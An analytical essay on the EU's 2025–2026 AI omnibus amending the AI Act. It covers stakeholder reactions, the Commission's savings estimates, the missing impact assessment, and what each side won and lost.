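Business groups welcomed the AI proposal but asked for different improvements, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Connect Europe and the GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, wanted the high-risk rules to start a full year after the standards were in place. SMEunited, an association of small businesses, also wanted the dates to depend on standards and official guidance. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates. The readiness test therefore had some industry support, mainly among companies that feared having to comply without standards.

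Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, wanted less regulation altogether, arguing that too much of it was holding back industrial AI, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, an article by the AI research project ALFIE. The European Digital SME Alliance called the proposal a step forward but doubted that simpler rules would make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. It wanted public authorities to favour European suppliers.

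Complaints continued after the agreement of May 2026. In July, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) summarised Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which found the EU's simplification drive too slow and too complicated. Martynas Barysas of BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, said that burden reduction was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks. The criticism covers about a dozen omnibus proposals in fields from farming to defence, and it fits the AI omnibus poorly, since Parliament and Council finished that one in eight months.

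### Raposo's objection that the law only bought time

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act itself overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that they only give the EU more time.

Her description fits the CV-screening tool well. If its maker launches it in January 2028, the tool will face nearly the same requirements on data, documentation and human oversight as under the original Act. The description fits regulated products less well, because Parliament and Council took machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules and the Commission can now limit duties that overlap with other product laws.

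Whether the Act overregulates is harder to settle, because the Commission and academics are predicting the effects of rules that companies have not yet had to follow. In 2021 the Commission put the maximum compliance cost at around €10,000 for a provider of high-risk AI that follows standard business procedures, with another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. In 2025 it acknowledged that it had no reliable figures, because most of the Act did not yet apply, and that costs would be much higher without standards. Academics also disagree. Parliament's research service cites Luca Holst and colleagues, who find that certain transparency requirements may affect innovation, and Karin Väyrynen and colleagues, who see the Act as a set of guardrails that could increase trust in AI.

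Those who want deeper cuts will have another opportunity in the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's ongoing review of the combined effect of the EU's digital laws. The Commission may propose further changes before its term ends in 2029.

### Rights groups, consumers and doctors

Shortly before the proposal appeared, civil society organisations and trade unions urged the Commission in a public letter not to reopen the AI Act or the GDPR at all. After the proposal was published, many of them focused on particular safeguards. In February 2026 a second letter called for Parliament and the Council to restore the requirement to register systems that providers had declared not to be high-risk.

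BEUC, the consumer organisation, said the changes went far beyond targeted modification. It objected to the delay, the end of the literacy and registration duties, the privileges for small mid-caps and the wider use of sensitive data for bias checks. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl called the omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". Joshua Franco of Amnesty International thought the Act's transparency requirements for high-risk systems were already weak and feared that people would have even less protection.

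The Standing Committee of European Doctors asked for a narrower set of changes. It wanted the law to keep companies' AI literacy duty, because doctors and nurses need to understand the systems they use. It also warned that a separate reform of medical device law could stop the AI Act's safeguards from applying to medical AI.

The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that includes employers and unions, also objected to abolishing registration, although it broadly supported the AI proposal and even the readiness test. It did not want a provider's decision that its system was not high-risk to remain purely internal. Perhaps because of this wider support, the critics had more success with registration than with the delay.

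### The data protection authorities' joint opinion

The EU's data protection authorities took a position between the Commission and its critics. *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* (Pingen, 2026) explains that they supported the aim of reducing administrative burdens but insisted that this must not weaken fundamental rights. In their joint opinion of 20 January 2026, they therefore accepted parts of the proposal that BEUC opposed. They would allow bias checks with sensitive data in more cases, under strict limits, and they welcomed an EU-level sandbox if data protection authorities were involved.

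The Commission wanted bodies that protect fundamental rights to request companies' documents through market surveillance authorities. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked legislators to make clear that those authorities would only be administrative points of contact, and that data protection authorities would keep their independence and powers.

Parliament and Council restored the "strictly necessary" standard for sensitive data and kept milder versions of the registration and AI literacy obligations. The authorities had hoped that some of the high-risk requirements would keep their original timetable, but none did.

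### The Draghi report and American pressure

The Commission's staff cited the Draghi report as part of the reason for the package. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote the report for the Commission in 2024 and argued that excessive regulation can make European companies less competitive. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk part of the AI Act until its drawbacks were better understood.

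There is less evidence of pressure from the United States. In *Omnibus to Nowhere*, Vauchez (2026) names the large American platforms and the Trump administration, along with European industry, far-right governments and the centre-right EPP, as supporters of a single deregulatory agenda. Their similar aims do not show that the US government obtained any particular provision.

American developers hardly dictated the law. CCIA Europe, which lobbies for them, publicly asked for the high-risk rules to start on fixed dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the law uses both. But the Commission had already proposed those dates as backstops, and Parliament and Council had their own reasons for fixing them. CCIA Europe also wanted older generative systems to have a year to start marking their output, but the law gave them four months. Parliament and Council added a ban on sexual deepfake tools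 after the scandal over Grok, an American chatbot, and kept the rules for general-purpose models. American developers did gain a single supervisor for many of their systems.

Vauchez also points out that the EPP used far-right votes in November 2025 to weaken an EU law on companies' duty of care. The AI omnibus had broad enough support in Parliament to pass without far-right votes.

### Did the substance change?

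The Commission assured Parliament and Council in its memorandum that the proposal would not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights. But in a working document published the same day, its staff acknowledged that the new timetable could delay the Act's benefits for those rights. They considered the delay proportionate because companies might otherwise face rules they could not follow, or could follow only at extreme cost, which would restrict the freedom to conduct a business.

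The staff's version is more convincing, because people have less protection until the rules start. The proposal would also have removed two duties outright, and one of them, AI literacy, had applied since February 2025.

In some respects, the adopted law changes the substance of the Act more than the proposal did. It narrows the definition of a safety component, so some AI in products is no longer high-risk. The Act's duties for deployers no longer apply to factories that use high-risk robots. Hiring tools launched during the delay may never have to comply. But the law also prohibits some systems that the 2024 Act allowed, and it gives the AI Office detailed powers to investigate and punish.

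The core requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data and human oversight, did not change in substance, but other parts of the Act did, so the claim that nothing substantive changed is only partly true. Calling the changes a "rollback" is also too simple, because they include new prohibitions.

### Where the savings come from

The Commission expected the AI proposal to save €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year. Five measures produce that estimate:

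| Measure | How the Commission calculated it | Savings per year |
|---|---|---|
| End of companies' literacy duty | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Later start of the high-risk rules | 34% of costs of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| More supervision by the AI Office | 62 fewer public posts × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Simpler documentation for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
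| End of registration for exempted systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |

AI literacy accounts for between half and three quarters of the total, and the €1,000 per company is little more than a guess. The Commission surveyed members of its AI Pact, companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early, and received 44 responses. About 36% of those who answered the question on literacy put their extra costs at €10,000 a year or less, while others named much higher sums. The Commission assumed that the average across all companies would be far lower, because large companies were overrepresented and many companies train their staff anyway. An average of €500 would have been just as plausible and would have halved these savings.

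Some reports greatly overstated the help for small companies. Eunews wrote that extending the privileges of smaller companies, including simplified documentation, would save at least €225 million a year. The staff document lists a saving of €2.5 million for that extension. The total reaches €225 million only with the savings linked to the literacy duty, which applied to companies of every size.

Even the €2.5 million in savings looks too high. The Commission started with 38,000 small mid-caps. It assumed that 41% of them use AI, that a third of those users also develop it, and that a tenth of the developers fall under the high-risk rules. That gives about 520 companies, not the Commission's 1,250. The Commission seems to have left out the 41%. With 520 companies, the savings would be about €1 million.

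To estimate the savings from the later start, the Commission looked at how much more companies would pay to comply without standards. In the same survey, 20% of respondents expected their costs to rise by more than 80%, about 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and about 27% a rise of 20% to 50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure. Using the midpoint of each range, 80% for the highest group, and zero for those who gave no figure produces the Commission's average of 34%. Excluding those who gave no figure would raise the average to about 57%. The Commission may therefore have underestimated these savings, although a percentage from so few companies is weak evidence either way.

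This saving also lasts only as long as companies would otherwise have to comply without standards. The Commission calculated it for a start date linked to the availability of the standards, but under the fixed dates, companies will face the extra cost if the standards are still missing in December 2027.

Parliament and Council then kept the literacy and registration duties. Without the savings counted for those two items, the estimated total falls to roughly €74 million to €210 million a year, nearly all of it from the delay. The softer literacy duty may still save companies some money, but the amount cannot be estimated with the Commission's method.

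The estimate omits several other effects. A company that doesn't have to comply for sixteen months avoids the whole cost for that time, but the Commission counted only the extra third. It put no figure on simplified quality management, which it expected to help about 7,000 SMEs, or on sandboxes and bias checks. It also didn't price the losses of people whom a biased system rejects during the delay, or what some companies had already spent preparing for August 2026. Such losses are hard to price, but they should be counted against the savings.

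### A proposal without an impact assessment

The Commission normally compares several options in an impact assessment before it proposes a law. It did not do so for the AI omnibus, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no options worth comparing. Its own guidelines require an assessment when it expects a major impact or has a choice between alternatives. An agreement between the EU institutions also provides for one, "as a general rule", for initiatives in the Commission's work programme, and the 2025 programme included the digital omnibus.

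The Commission pointed to its consultations instead:

| Consultation in 2025 | Period | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Three consultations on AI uptake, cybersecurity and data | 9 April to 20 July | 718 |
| Call for evidence on the whole package | 16 September to 14 October | 513 |
| Panel of SMEs | 4 September to 16 October | 106 |
| Survey of AI Pact members | 16 to 30 September | 44 |

The 718 replies are a respectable number for a few months, but many had little to do with the AI Act. They include replies on cybersecurity and data policy, where simplification was only one part of the questionnaire. Respondents had no draft law to review, so they could not comment on the Commission's later wording of the readiness test or the transfer of supervision to the AI Office.

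The answers support part of the Commission's case. Of the companies developing AI that took part in the consultation on AI uptake, 77.5% named the lack of standards and other support as their main obstacle. In the SME panel, by contrast, only 18% of companies mentioned access to standards, guidance and similar tools, while 30% were unsure which rules applied to them. A later date gives the unsure companies more time to find out, but clear guidelines would help them more. Respondents from all groups asked for targeted changes rather than an overhaul of the Act, and NGOs, unions and citizens warned against lowering its protection.

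The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, objects that the Commission presented the package as technical but proposed substantive changes without properly assessing their impact. The objection is right about the most important provision, because deciding when employers must tell applicants about a hiring tool is a political choice. Other parts of the package are technical, such as the list of codes for notified bodies. The Commission also had real alternatives, as the Danish discussion note showed.

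The European Ombudsman has criticised the Commission for similar omissions in other cases. Its *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) concerns an omnibus on companies' sustainability duties and proposals on farm policy and migrant smuggling. The Commission skipped impact assessments for all of them because it considered them urgent. The ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, found shortcomings that together amounted to maladministration. For example, the Commission gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability omnibus.

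That finding does not cover the AI omnibus, for which the Commission gave a different reason. The Commission also published its staff analysis with the proposal, whereas in the other cases Anjinho criticised it for publishing such documents late. But two of her objections also apply to the AI omnibus. She doubts that a call for evidence is enough, because it takes place before people can see what the Commission intends to propose. She also questions whether "reality checks", meetings at which the Commission asks participants about their practical experience, represent everyone fairly. The Commission held one on the AI Act on 16 September 2025.

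In April 2026 the Commission announced a separate approach for "targeted initiatives", which make existing laws more efficient without significantly altering their objectives. It had described the digital omnibus in much the same way. Anjinho closed her inquiry in June without taking a final position on them, because the details were still unclear. If the new approach becomes an easy way to avoid full assessments, the AI omnibus will have been an early example.

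Parliament and Council did not supply the missing analysis. The staff document could not cover the move of machinery or the ban on sexual deepfake tools, because neither was in the proposal.

### Does the delay reward the unprepared?

During the consultations, NGOs, some citizens and some standardisation bodies warned that delaying the rules would discourage companies from investing in compliance. A company that paid to have its hiring tool ready for August 2026 gained no advantage over a competitor that waited, and the competitor's tool may stay exempt.

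Supporters of the delay reply that companies were not solely responsible for being unprepared, since the promised standards and guidelines had not arrived. The survey of AI Pact members gives this reply some support. Although these companies had volunteered to start early, 75% of those surveyed reported unclear requirements or missing guidance, and 52.5% named the late standards. But these answers concern what made compliance difficult, and a company can find a rule difficult without wanting to postpone it.

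The early company's work also keeps most of its value, and it will not have to rush in 2027.

These replies justify some delay, but they do not explain why a company that did nothing should get the same treatment as one that tried to prepare. Parliament and Council could have kept the original date and suspended fines for companies that could show serious preparation. That would have given every company a reason to start preparing, though it would have been harder to administer, and providers of biometric systems would still have needed separate relief where no notified body was available.

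### What each side won and lost

Between the proposal and the law, no side got everything it asked for:

| Side | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Later dates, more supervision by the AI Office, wider use of sensitive data for bias checks | The readiness test, the end of the literacy and registration duties, the power to write most of the AI Office's procedures itself |
| Large technology companies | Fixed dates, a single supervisor for many of their systems | A longer grace period for marking AI content |
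| Manufacturers | Machinery outside the direct scope of the high-risk rules | The same treatment for lifts, toys and medical devices |
| Smaller companies | Simpler paperwork, lower maximum fines for small mid-caps | A start date that depends on standards |
| Civil society, unions and consumer groups | Registration, a softer literacy duty, the ban on sexual deepfake tools | The original dates, the Act's direct protection for workers who use high-risk machines |
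| Data protection authorities | The "strictly necessary" standard, registration, a softer literacy duty | The original timetable for the high-risk rules |
| Critics of overregulation | More time | A lighter set of core requirements |

The critics won back the registration requirement, the cheapest item in the Commission's own estimates at €100 per company. They also won back the most expensive item, the AI literacy requirement, though in a form that requires less of employers. They gained nothing on the dates of the high-risk rules, because Parliament and Council adopted the latest of the dates the Commission had proposed.
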